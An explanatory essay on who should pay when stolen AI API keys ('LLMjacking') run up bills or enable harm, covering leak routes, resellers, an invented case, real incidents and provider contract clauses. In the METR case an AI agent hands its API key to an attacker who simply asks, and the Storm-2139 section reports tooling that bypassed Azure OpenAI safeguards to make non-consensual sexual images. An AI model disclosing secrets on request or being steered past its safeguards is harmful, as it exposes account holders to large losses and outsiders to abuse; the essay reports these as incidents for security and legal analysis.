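# Who should bear liability when a stolen key is used to cause AI harm

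## What a stolen key is, who is involved, and what is lost

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with every request to an online service to prove which account is calling and should be charged. Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, issue these keys to their customers. Anyone who copies a key can run the same models at the customer's expense. Researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking for this and followed its spread in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). The word also covers the use of stolen cloud logins.

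The theft of a key can cause two kinds of loss. One is the usage bill, the charges the thief runs up on the account. The other is outsider harm, the loss that the thief's AI outputs cause to people who have no contract with the companies involved, for instance through fraud or fabricated sexual images. Courts can rarely make the thief pay for either, so each loss falls on the customer, the company that sold the access, the company that built the model, or the victim, depending on liability rules.

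### How a key works

The customer's program sends a request with the key attached. The service looks up the key's account, checks that the key is still active, runs the model and returns the answer. Then it counts the tokens (chunks of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) that the model read and wrote, and adds the charge to the account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request.

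*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the internet standard for bearer tokens, which are closely related to API keys and can be used by anyone who has them. Ordinary API keys work the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project for billing but does not identify the caller, and "anyone from anywhere" can use a new key until its owner adds restrictions. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number because if somebody else obtains it, the charges fall on the owner. The comparison is fair as to how the charges arise, but card payments have their own body of law on who finally pays, and API keys have no equivalent.

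A key does not identify the person using it, so the platform's records show which account a request came from, and perhaps the network address, but not who sent it. This makes it hard for a theft victim to prove that it did not make the calls itself. It also lets a customer run up a bill and then falsely report a theft, which is called first-party fraud. Any rule that forgives stolen usage has to address both problems.

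Owners can limit a key to certain applications or network addresses and set a hard spending limit, which stops service when charges reach a set amount. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* warns that alerts alone do not stop traffic, and that a hard limit can block the customer's legitimate requests and spending may run slightly past it. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, reports that Google is moving its Gemini models to keys bound to a service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. This gives the owner finer control over what the key can do, but a thief who uses it still looks to the platform like the owner's software.

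### How keys leak, and what thieves do with them

Many leaks begin with a mistake by a legitimate key holder, such as a programmer who publishes code with the key written into it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in 2025, 81% more than the year before. That figure counts leaked strings, whether or not they still work. In one subset that GitGuardian checked, configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, only 2,117 of 24,008 secrets still worked. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian tracks start outside code repositories, in places like workplace chat and ticketing systems.

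Keys also leak through finished websites and apps. If a developer builds a key into a web page or a phone app, any visitor who knows where to look can copy it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, scanned about ten million websites and tested the keys they found, so their figures are smaller and more reliable than GitGuardian's. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, 181 of them for OpenAI. Exposed keys stayed public for 12 months on average. About a quarter of the OpenAI keys were in material that the website had loaded from another company, so the site that exposes a key is not always the one that made the mistake. When the researchers emailed the site owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared from the pages within two weeks, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. Deleting a key from a page does not deactivate it, so anyone who copied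 it earlier can still use it.

The account holder may also have done nothing wrong beyond trusting a supplier. Firms give their keys to outside services that test or monitor AI software, and a thief who breaks into one of these services can steal many customers' keys at once. In May 2026, one such service, Braintrust, told its customers to replace their keys after a break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

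Some thieves use the models themselves. In 2024 Sysdig read the logs of stolen Amazon cloud accounts and found that about 95% of the prompts it analysed were role-playing conversations, most of them sexual. One user was apparently a student in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services, working on a university project about chatbots. These logs probably make the thieves look less harmful than they are, because some attackers check whether an account records prompts before they use it, and Sysdig could only study those who did not.

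Others sell the access, a business that has grown quickly. In November 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, reported on gateways it calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access at a steep discount. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one that ran up almost $1 million in model costs for a single company while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Mandiant on charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and on how some criminals break in while others run the resale.

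A buyer of cheap access may not know any of this. Many resellers operate openly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of them in *What the Middleman Delivers* and accused none of using stolen keys, though ten charged less than the official price. People use resellers for the discount, for easier payment, or because the developer does not serve their country. A buyer usually cannot see how a reseller obtains the model's answers, so a low price is a reason for suspicion but little more.

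### The parties, and two ways to buy a model

Few thefts involve every one of these parties, but any of them can appear.

| Party | Role | Has a contract with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thief | Takes the key, then uses it or sells it | Nobody relevant |
| Reseller | Sells access that runs on stolen keys | Its buyers |
| Buyer | Uses the model through the reseller, knowingly or not | The reseller |
| Account holder | The person or firm in whose name the platform issued the key | The platform and its own suppliers |
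| Supplier | Stores the account holder's key in order to provide some other service | The account holder |
| Platform | Runs the service that the key opens, and sends the bill | The account holder, and the model developer if that is a separate company |
| Model developer | Trained the model and set its safeguards | The platform, or the account holder if it sells direct |
| Outsider | Suffers harm from the thief's use | None of the account holder, platform or developer |

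Whether the platform and the model developer are separate companies depends on how the account holder bought access. If a firm opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic and creates a key there, one company sends the bill, handles the traffic, sets the safeguards and can switch off the key, so there is no separate platform to blame if something goes wrong.

The firm can instead go through a cloud platform, which rents out computing power and offers models that other companies trained. The thieves Sysdig watched took this route, using stolen Amazon logins to run Anthropic's model, Claude, on an Amazon service called Bedrock. Amazon deals with the customer and sends the bill, while Anthropic decided in training what the model would refuse to do. Responsibility is therefore split, and an outsider who wants to sue has to work out which company could have done something to prevent the harm.

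Cloud logins usually give access to far more than an AI model. In several of the incidents Sugue describes, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim had never enabled. A company can therefore receive a very large bill for AI it never decided to use.

### Why the bill and the harm need separate answers

One could argue that whoever let the key leak should bear both the unauthorized charges and the harm done with the key, because one careless act led to both and a single rule would be easy to apply. OpenAI mentions the two together when it warns that a leaked key can lead to unauthorized charges or to activity that breaks its terms of service.

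The size of the bill has almost no relation to the harm done to outsiders. Role-players who chat all night on a stolen account run up a large bill and probably hurt no outsider. A fraudster might take somebody's savings with a few hundred convincing messages that use a few dollars' worth of tokens. The two losses therefore need different precautions. A spending cap limits the bill but doesn't affect what the model writes before the money runs out. Safeguards that make a model refuse to help with fraud can reduce harm to outsiders, but they don't lower the bill for a million harmless requests.

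The legal relationships differ as well. The account holder and the platform have a contract, which can set in advance, fairly or not, who pays for stolen usage, but the outsider has agreed to nothing. If the platform forgives the bill, it loses what the computing cost, which is presumably less than the listed charge, although a cloud platform may still owe the developer a share. Nobody can forgive the outsider's loss in that way, because the money has gone to a criminal.

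The account holder's carelessness may still be a reason to charge it with some of each loss. But that argument has to be made separately for the bill and the harm, because the alternatives differ. For the bill, the main alternative is to charge the platform. For the harm, it may be to charge the platform or the developer, or to leave the victim uncompensated. John Hultquist of Google's threat-intelligence group, whom Sugue quotes, says that locking down these accounts saves their owners money and also protects "the broader community" from cheap automated attacks. An owner who thinks only about its own bill will ignore the benefit to others and may spend too little on security.

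### An invented case

In this invented example, a small firm spends $200 a month on an AI model, which its software reaches with an API key. The key leaks, and a thief begins running up charges of $2,000 an hour on the firm's account by using the model.

| Hour | Event | Bill so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The thief starts | $0 |
| 2 | The platform sends the firm an alert | $4,000 |
| 30 | The firm reports the theft | $60,000 |
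| 40 | The platform cuts the key off | $80,000 |

Someone, either the thief or a buyer, uses the outputs to defraud an outsider of $400,000. Nobody finds the culprit.

The thief passes the firm's normal monthly spending in six minutes, and the final bill equals more than 33 years of ordinary use. Of that bill, $4,000 was spent before anyone had a warning, $56,000 between the alert and the firm's report, and $20,000 between the report and the cut-off. The rate of spending is $48,000 a day, less than half of what Mandiant saw in the worst real thefts.

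Several facts are unknown, and each could change who ought to pay: how the key leaked, whether anyone at the firm read the alert, whether the platform trained the model itself, and when the fraudster had everything needed for the fraud. If the fraudster had it all within the first hour, faster reactions by the firm and the platform would have cut the bill but not the outsider's loss.

### The legal vocabulary

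Under negligence, a party is liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. The firm may be negligent if it published the key, and the platform may be negligent if it took too long to act on a report by taking ten hours. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so under it a platform or developer could owe the outsider money even if it had done everything properly.

A careless party often argues that the criminal was the real cause of the harm. In law, a superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as ending the responsibility of whoever was careless earlier. If the firm wins that argument over the $400,000, its carelessness with the key no longer supports the outsider's claim.

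If the firm loses it, the court may have to divide the loss. Under comparative fault, each party bears a share equal to its percentage of blame. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a court puts 50% on the thief, 40% on the firm and 10% on the platform. The firm owes $160,000, the platform owes $40,000, and the thief, whom nobody can find, owes the remaining $200,000. The thief is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay or out of reach of a court award, so the outsider goes without that half. Joint and several liability would instead let the victim collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. The outsider could take all $400,000 from the platform, which would then have to try to recover the other $360,000 from the firm and the thief.

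An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from claims by others. If the firm indemnified the platform when the firm opened its account, and the indemnity covers this kind of claim, the platform can pass its share of the liability back to the firm, however little blame the court assigned to the firm.

The least-cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. People use this idea from the economics of law mostly to argue about what a rule should be. They argue that making this party pay will lead it to take the precaution next time. The idea can be hard to apply, as with the last $20,000 of the invented bill, where the least-cost avoider could be either the platform or the firm. The platform already had the firm's report and took ten hours to act on it. But the firm could have stopped the spending itself at hour 30 if the platform lets customers delete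 their own keys, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

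## Establishing how the key was lost and who could have stopped its use

Dividing the losses in the invented case requires knowing what happened and when. The alert at hour 2, the report at hour 30 and the cut-off at hour 40 all leave time records. The date of the leak is still missing, and hour 0 marks only the start of heavy spending.

### Dating the theft

A key can leak months before anyone misuses it. In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal systems. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company spotted the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used the key to take over LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' credentials. That version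 was up for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Four and a half hours after its release, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM had five months to revoke its key, while its users had a few hours to revoke theirs. A user who lost a login this way can also date the theft to a two-hour window and show that it began with someone else's mistake.

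The time between a key's exposure and its misuse is weak evidence of where a thief found it. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports handling cases in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes. Yet the exposed keys that Demir and colleagues found had stayed public for a year on average. If a firm's key was both in its public code and in a supplier's hacked database, timing alone won't show which copy the thief used.

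The first misuse of a stolen key usually comes before the first large charge. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes how thieves test a stolen key by asking the model for a single token of output. An answer proves that the key works, and the test costs almost nothing and causes no visible jump in activity. An investigator therefore has to look for the first call that the key's legitimate users didn't make. In the invented case, a one-token test the day before hour 0 would move the first misuse back by a day, though blaming anyone for missing that test would hardly be fair.

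The useful facts about alerts are when the platform sent them, to whom, and whether the thief had switched them off. According to Unit 42, thieves who get into a developer's whole account, rather than just stealing a key, can create new keys, remove billing limits, and disable alerts and logging. If the invented firm had received no alert, that could mean it never set one up or that the thief had access to its whole account.

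Key holders also get warnings from outside. Trend Micro's timeline of a break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, includes a customer's post on X saying that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on April 10, 2026, nine days before Vercel announced the break-in. If that single post is accurate, OpenAI knew about the leaked key before Vercel had told its customers anything, and this customer had nine days' notice that others probably did not.

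The last unauthorized call on the account is a safer end date than the deletion of the stolen key, because the thief may still have access after the key is deleted. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one thief who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get round limits, and a group Google calls UNC6993 that tried to generate extra keys once it was inside.

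### Separating the thief's calls from the owner's

A request made with a stolen cloud login looks as legitimate as one made with a stolen key, according to Red Sky Alliance, which publishes security warnings. An investigator therefore has to rely on the circumstances of the request, such as the network address, the software that sent it, the model chosen and the time of day.

Resale traffic is often easy to recognise in bulk. The security company CrowdStrike studied an account that received nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed it down. Business Standard (2026) reports that the requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, which is consistent with many customers using one account. The thief also sent small "health checks" to see whether the service was still up. Unit 42 traced some malicious calls to servers running new-api, a program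 popular with resellers, and published the network addresses.

Separating the thief's calls from the owner's matters more when the owner already spends heavily and irregularly, because it could determine liability for most of the bill. It matters little for the invented firm, whose own use accounts for roughly $11 of the $80,000 because it normally spends about 27 cents an hour. The same is true of the small developer in Mexico whose usual $180 a month became $82,314 in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

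The evidence is scattered among the parties:

| Party | Records it is likely to hold | What may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | Time, key, model, token count and network address of each call; alerts sent; changes to limits; support messages | The text of prompts and answers |
| Account holder | Its software's own logs, code history, staff logins, a list of who had the key | Detailed cloud logs that it never switched on |
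| Supplier | Records of its own break-in | Any view of how the thief used the key |
| Model developer, if separate | Refusals and safety warnings, if its agreement with the platform gives it that data | The customer's identity |
| Outsider | The scam messages or images, and payment records | Any link to a particular account |

Cloud services differ in what they record by default. Red Canary, a security company, says Amazon's standard log covers the calls that matter for LLMjacking, while customers of Microsoft's Azure will see very little unless they add a gateway in front of the service. Google Cloud logs administrative activity, and customers can choose to record more. An account holder without these logs will struggle to prove what happened, even if it was not careless with the key.

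The text of the prompts matters most to the outsider, because connecting a scam message to the stolen account requires finding that message, or something very close to it, among the model's answers. Some businesses, for good privacy reasons, arrange for the platform to keep no prompts, and then the connection may be impossible to prove. Billing records would still show the size of the bill, so the missing log can ruin the claim over the $400,000 without affecting the claim over the $80,000.

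### Testing whether the theft was real

The best evidence that a claim is not first-party fraud is a trace of the leak that the claimant didn't create, such as a supplier's breach notice or a warning from the platform. The next best is the record of the calls, which can show whether they came from addresses the firm had never used and whether the answers ever reached the firm's own product. If text from the disputed calls later appeared on the firm's website, the claim is false.

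These tests fail in two situations. A dishonest firm could sell its key to a reseller and then report a theft, and the traffic would look just like that from a real theft. Investigators would need to find the payment, or signs that the firm kept the key working after it knew of the misuse. A thief who breaks into a firm's server can also send calls from the firm's own address, so an honest victim would fail the address test.

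Requiring the firm to prove its innocence would be hard on it, since the platform has the network addresses and the firm may not. It seems fairer for each side to produce the records it controls, and to count missing records against the side that should have kept them. The firm can also hire an independent investigator, although this can easily cost more than a small disputed bill.

### METR: three weeks on an account with no limit

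METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, published an unusually full account of a theft in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a Google login page. The researcher had largely let an AI write the app's code, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got one of the agents to reveal its API key by asking for it. The attacker also installed a separate credential to get back into the server.

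Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of a model developer's services, or about $29,000 a day. METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its normal work involves huge volumes of requests and many strange error messages, so it had learned to ignore both. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests the service had rejected for exceeding rate limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to worry about and, at the time, could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

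The first two reasons concern METR's own habits. Someone there eventually noticed that the increase was not part of a planned evaluation, and a weekly comparison of usage against planned work would presumably have caught it sooner. But only the company that issued the key could have provided the missing limit. METR also received no invoice because its credits were free, and for an ordinary customer an invoice is a slow but fairly reliable way to learn of a theft.

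Preventing the leak itself would probably have taken little effort. METR has since tightened its policy on putting its credentials on outside machines, added a security review before researchers publish an app, and set up spending alerts where it can.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server through a search, probably of lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. It does not name the developer or say whether the developer could have spotted the theft earlier. It also does not describe what the thief produced, so nobody can tell whether outsiders were harmed. The case never tested who should pay, because the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits and not a direct loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out. The developer bore whatever the computing cost.

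METR's handling is still a good model for testing a theft claim. It shut down the server and copied its contents, replaced the credentials, told the developer, and had its security consultant, Calif, check the findings and do its own assessment. Several AI companies saw METR's account before publication and asked for minor wording changes, so the account isn't wholly independent, but METR had no bill to avoid and the account does not make it look good.

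### Jet Night: a bill of nearly $1 million

A reseller called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while one company's account ran up almost $1 million in costs. Both figures come from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Mandiant and Google's threat-intelligence group. Antipov adds that the attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

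The victim's $1 million loss probably took longer than eight hours to build up. Antipov ties both figures to the same incident but doesn't say that the whole sum accumulated in that time. Muncaster quotes Google as saying that charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and as describing the $1 million totals as cumulative. It would be strange to describe the charges this way if $1 million had built up in one day.

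Who could have stopped the spending depends on how quickly it happened. If the money was spent in eight hours, perhaps overnight, only an automatic limit would have helped, and the fair complaint is about who failed to set or offer one. If it took a week or more, someone at the victim company could have looked at the account, and the platform had days to ask about it.

Automatic limits can work at this speed. In CrowdStrike's case, the service's rate limit, which slows down an account that sends too many requests at once, cut short a burst of more than 1,600 requests a second. A rate limit can't replace a spending cap, though, because a thief can keep requests just below the limit. Unit 42 says many providers set no ceiling on tokens, to avoid interrupting customers whose needs are unpredictable, and bill only at the end of a cycle. That default is reasonable for a big company running a hospital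 booking system but dangerous for a firm that spends $200 a month.

Google mostly recommends steps for customers, such as restricting keys, capping spending and treating any unexpected activation of an AI service as an emergency. These steps are sensible, but Google sells cloud services and has little reason to dwell on what a platform might do. Unit 42's parent company sells products that manage keys and spending, so it also has a commercial interest in the advice Unit 42 gives.

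Careful customers can lose credentials as well. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a fake portal where UNC6993 persuaded people to paste in data from a real AI service, including an active access token. The group used the token to get past both the password and the second login check.

Google's finding that Jet Night runs on stolen keys is an inference; David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, writes that Google "believes" it. Antipov, Sugue and Muncaster, in their accounts of the report, do not say how this victim lost its access, whether it had set a cap, or whether the platform later reduced the bill. Without those facts, the case is good evidence of how large a loss can get, but not of who was at fault.

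### Storm-2139: stolen keys and harmful images

A spending cap would have done little in the third case, where the main harm was to people in fabricated pictures. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered people making illicit content with keys to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, and found that the keys belonged to legitimate customers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, combined the keys with software that bypassed the service's safeguards. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* says the group used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make images, including sexual ones of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft alleges that the group did this for payment, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake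 cybercrime network in lawsuit*.

Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under federal computer-crime, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, plus two under Virginia law. Microsoft did not yet know who all the defendants were. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website it considered central to the operation. Tech Monitor reports that members of the group then quarrelled, as some guessed at who was in the lawsuit and others tried to shift the blame.

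Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four developers of the tools, living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges in its amended complaint that one of them, Arian Yadegarnia, controlled stolen Azure keys as well as the code for the tool. According to The Record, the company had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

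These orders stopped some of the conduct but did not compensate anyone, including the women in the pictures and the customers whose accounts the group used. A preliminary injunction also rests on a judge's view that the plaintiff will probably win, so it does not prove the allegations. Microsoft took seven months to get from discovering the misuse to naming anyone publicly, even with its own traffic records and a specialist legal team, which a person who finds a fabricated picture of herself online does not have.

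Customers might have kept their keys out of the group's hands, but once the group had them, only Microsoft and OpenAI could block a request for a sexual image. How the customers lost their keys is much less clear. Microsoft said in its original complaint that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. It later announced that the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but this does not establish who exposed them, or whether a particular customer or one of its suppliers was careless. The case also leaves open whether Microsoft's safeguards were good enough. As the plaintiff, Microsoft had good reason to describe the group's skill at getting round them.

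### How common this is

No reliable figure exists for how often stolen access leads to AI harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to analyse public records of AI incidents, compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings. It codes each incident for the type of risk, who suffered, where the harm arose, and which company provided or deployed the system, but not for whether the culprit was using someone else's account. A fraud committed with a stolen key could appear under fraud, and the theft itself under security weaknesses, alongside many unrelated events.

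A new code would not entirely solve the problem. Companies themselves report fewer than 2% of the incidents, and the method counts an ongoing episode as a single incident. The AI Incident Database, one of the study's sources, has an entry on LLMjacking, drawn from Sysdig's research, that covers a whole wave of thefts. Counting entries would make stolen access look rarer than it is.

### Who could have acted, and at what cost

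A theft is usually easiest to stop before it happens, and platforms and outside researchers can help the account holder do that. Keys often have no expiry date, so a platform could make new ones expire by default. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project, started by the security researcher Silas Cutler, that scans the internet for exposed keys and reports them. If one researcher can start such a project, a large platform has the resources to look for its own keys.

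Detection works best when the platform and the account holder both take part, because the platform sees every call as it happens and the account holder knows what its own use should look like. When a firm's use is as regular as the invented firm's, a sudden jump is suspicious in itself, and the platform could automatically ask the firm to confirm it. The same rule would have produced constant false alarms for METR.

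Refusal is the hardest step to assess. A model can refuse to make a sexual picture of a named actress with little risk of offending honest customers. But a message that persuades someone to move their savings may look like any other sales letter, and a safeguard strict enough to catch it would also refuse much legitimate work. Even a successful refusal might only send the fraudster to another model, or to an ordinary subscription that costs a few dollars.

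The last column below applies each step to the invented case on its own, and the sums overlap.

| Control point | Who could have acted | Main step and its cost | Effect in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak | Account holder; supplier, if it held the key; platform | Keep the key out of public code and restrict where it works: some staff time. Expire and search for keys: engineering work for the platform | Saves the $80,000; the $400,000 only if the fraudster had no other access |
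| Detection | Platform and account holder | Flag spending far above normal: cheap for steady customers, many false alarms for others. Have someone read alerts at night: costly for a small firm | A response at hour 2 saves $76,000 |
| Limit | Platform must offer a cap; account holder must set it | Cap spending at $1,000: the firm's own product may stop in a busy month | Stops the thief after about 30 minutes and saves about $79,000 |
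| Cut-off | Platform; account holder, if it can delete its own key | Disable the key on report: staff on call at the platform, and the firm's software stops until it has a new key | Action at hour 30 saves $20,000 |
| Refusal | Model developer; platform, if it adds its own filters | Block fraudulent requests: honest users lose some legitimate answers | Could prevent the $400,000 fraud if the request was recognisable; barely changes the bill |

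## What the contracts say about the bill and about outsiders' claims

The contract the invented firm accepted when it opened its account may settle who owes the $80,000, regardless of who could have stopped the thief most cheaply. Providers write these agreements, and most business customers click to accept them without negotiating. The big providers all start from the rule that the account holder is responsible for what happens on its account. They differ much more over who pays when an outsider sues.

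### The main clauses

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), last revised its Customer Agreement in June 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to its API keys. The OpenAI clauses below come from the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement. OpenAI replaced that text with one dated January 1, 2026, but the copy of the agreement that the US government approved for its own buyers in April 2026 has identical account clauses.

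| Clause | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account activity | Customer responsible for all of it, authorized or not, except so far as AWS's own breach caused it (2.1) | Customer responsible for all of it (3.2) | Customer responsible for all of it (D.5) |
| Reporting a theft | No express duty, but the customer must cut off a user it knows is breaking the rules (2.5) | Prompt notice once the customer becomes aware of unauthorized access (3.1) | Prompt notice once the customer believes someone has compromised the account (D.5) |
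| Fees | Customer pays for use of the services (3.1) | Non-refundable, with narrow exceptions; 30 days to dispute an invoice (6.1, 6.4) | Customer pays the fees its account incurs (H.1) |
| Customer's indemnity | Outsiders' claims over any activity under the account (7.1) | Outsiders' claims related to use that breaks the agreement, or to the customer's apps, prompts or outputs (13.2) | Outsiders' claims related to prompts or misuse by the customer or "its Users" (K.2) |
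| Liability cap | 12 months' payments; does not limit fees or indemnity (9.2) | 12 months' payments; does not limit fees, indemnity or gross negligence (14.2) | 12 months' fees; does not limit indemnity, and no mention of unpaid fees (L.3) |
| Suspension | AWS may suspend at once, on notice, if the use could be fraudulent (4.1) | OpenAI may suspend to stop a security emergency, without prior notice if necessary (8.2) | Anthropic may suspend if it reasonably believes someone is attacking the service or breaking its rules (I.3) |

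Every provider in the table keeps the right to suspend an account, but none promises to use it. This limits AWS's exception for its own breach, because the customer escapes responsibility only if AWS breaks a promise, and AWS promises little about stolen credentials. Its security clause (1.3) commits it to reasonable measures that help customers secure their content, but sets no deadline for acting on a theft report. The exception might apply if AWS itself leaked the key, but probably not if AWS took ten hours to answer a report.

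The agreements also differ on whether a customer can withhold payment during a dispute. AWS requires payment "without setoff or counterclaim", so a customer with a complaint has to pay first. OpenAI's customers have thirty days to dispute an invoice and meanwhile need to pay only the undisputed part. Anthropic can require customers to buy credits in advance. Prepayment probably protects a small firm better than any clause in the table, since a thief can spend only the balance unless the firm has turned on automatic top-ups.

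Anthropic's liability cap leaves room for a customer to dispute a large bill. AWS and OpenAI state that their caps don't limit the fees a customer owes, but Anthropic makes an exception only for indemnities. The invented firm could therefore argue that it owes at most twelve months' fees, or $2,400, on an $80,000 bill. I don't expect this argument to work, because the cap limits liability for "damages", and lawyers distinguish damages from a debt for a service at an agreed price. The firm's reading would also let any customer whose use grew quickly refuse to pay for most of it.

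Google Cloud (2026) likewise makes customers responsible for their API keys and for any use of their accounts. It added a suspension clause on generative-AI safety and abuse in October 2024, according to its change log. A machine-written summary on ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks online terms, reports that Google widened its billing and suspension rights around September 2026 against customers who act dishonestly or try to avoid fees. That change should not affect an honest theft victim unless Google suspects the customer of fraud.

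The versions of Microsoft's customer agreement used up to 2025 required customers to keep their credentials confidential, report possible misuse promptly, and defend Microsoft against claims that their use of a product had harmed someone else. The main difficulty with this last duty, and with Anthropic's indemnity, is whether a thief's use counts as the customer's.

### Whether the indemnity covers a thief's prompts

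The indemnity matters when an outsider sues the platform or the developer instead of, or along with, the account holder. An outsider would often prefer to sue those companies because they have money.

AWS's clause almost certainly covers claims that arise from a thief's use of a customer's account. The customer must defend AWS and pay its losses from outsiders' claims about use of the services, including "any activities under your AWS account". AWS also defines an End User as anyone who uses the services under the customer's account, and doesn't require that the customer gave them access. The duty applies even if the customer wasn't careless. The standard text doesn't reduce it if AWS was careless either, but the clause never mentions AWS's own negligence, and many US courts, including Washington's, want clear language before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

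The clause also requires the customer to reimburse AWS for its lawyers and for its employees' time, at AWS's hourly rates, if the outsider subpoenas AWS's records to trace the scam messages. In return, the customer controls the defence. AWS loses the indemnity if it fails to give prompt written notice of the claim.

Anthropic's agreement has an equally broad rule on account activity but doesn't repeat it in the indemnity. Under the indemnity, the customer covers claims related to "Inputs", meaning whatever the customer or its Users submit, and claims related to use by either that breaks Anthropic's rules. The agreement defines Users as the customer's own customers and end users, to whom it offers products built on the model.

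A thief who copies a key and calls the model directly fits neither description, because the thief isn't the customer and has never used the customer's product.

Anthropic could reply that because the customer is responsible for all account activity, the thief's prompts count as the customer's own. But being responsible for an act is different from having done it. AWS's agreement contains the wording Anthropic would need for this argument. Its clause 2.5 treats customers as having taken any action they "permit, assist or facilitate", and its indemnity names account activity. Anthropic could also say that an "end user" is whoever is using the account, but that ignores the rest of the definition, which ties Users to products the customer makes available.

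Courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's agreement rules this out by providing that neither side counts as the drafter (M.6), so the firm would have to win on the wording alone, and I think it probably would. The answer could change if the attacker got in through the firm's public chatbot rather than with a stolen key, because a person who abuses a product is still using it.

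If the indemnity doesn't apply, Anthropic can still claim that the firm breached its general responsibility for the account. The cap would limit that claim to twelve months' fees, which is $2,400 for the invented firm, but the cap doesn't apply to the indemnity. The size of the firm's liability therefore depends heavily on who counts as a User.

OpenAI's wording is closer to AWS's. Its indemnity covers claims related to use that violates the agreement, whoever the user was, and the agreement defines an End User as any party who gets access under the customer's account. But the definition's examples, such as employees and students, are all people the customer authorized, so a theft victim could argue that a thief isn't an End User. The victim could also argue that a thief who never joined the agreement can't violate it. These arguments give the customer some basis for contesting the indemnity,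 though less than Anthropic's customer has.

The version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers drops the customer's indemnity but keeps the clause on account activity. OpenAI had little choice, since federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. Even so, the agreement weakens any claim that a provider can't do business without the indemnity.

Providers give customers much less in return. If the outsider sues the firm, the firm can pass the claim to its provider only if it concerns intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to outputs that infringe copyright or similar rights, and AWS's and Anthropic's promises also cover only intellectual property, so none of them covers a fraud victim's claim.

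### Buying the model through a cloud platform

If the firm had bought Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, it would have a contract with AWS, and AWS would have one with Anthropic that customers and outsiders normally can't read. The firm may also have accepted some conditions from Anthropic, because AWS's agreement allows for separate terms that come with another company's product (1.2). The outsider has signed none of these agreements, so the liability caps in them don't limit what the outsider can claim. Whether the outsider has a claim at all depends on law outside contract.

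Who bears the outsider's loss can depend on whether the firm bought access to the model through AWS or directly from Anthropic. AWS's customers indemnify AWS and its "licensors", a word the agreement doesn't define. If Anthropic counts as a licensor because AWS offers its model, the firm has promised to cover Anthropic against claims over any activity on the account. Anthropic probably wouldn't get that protection from a customer who bought from it directly. It would be up to Anthropic, rather than AWS, to press this claim, and an exception in the clause on third-party rights (11.11) seems to allow it.

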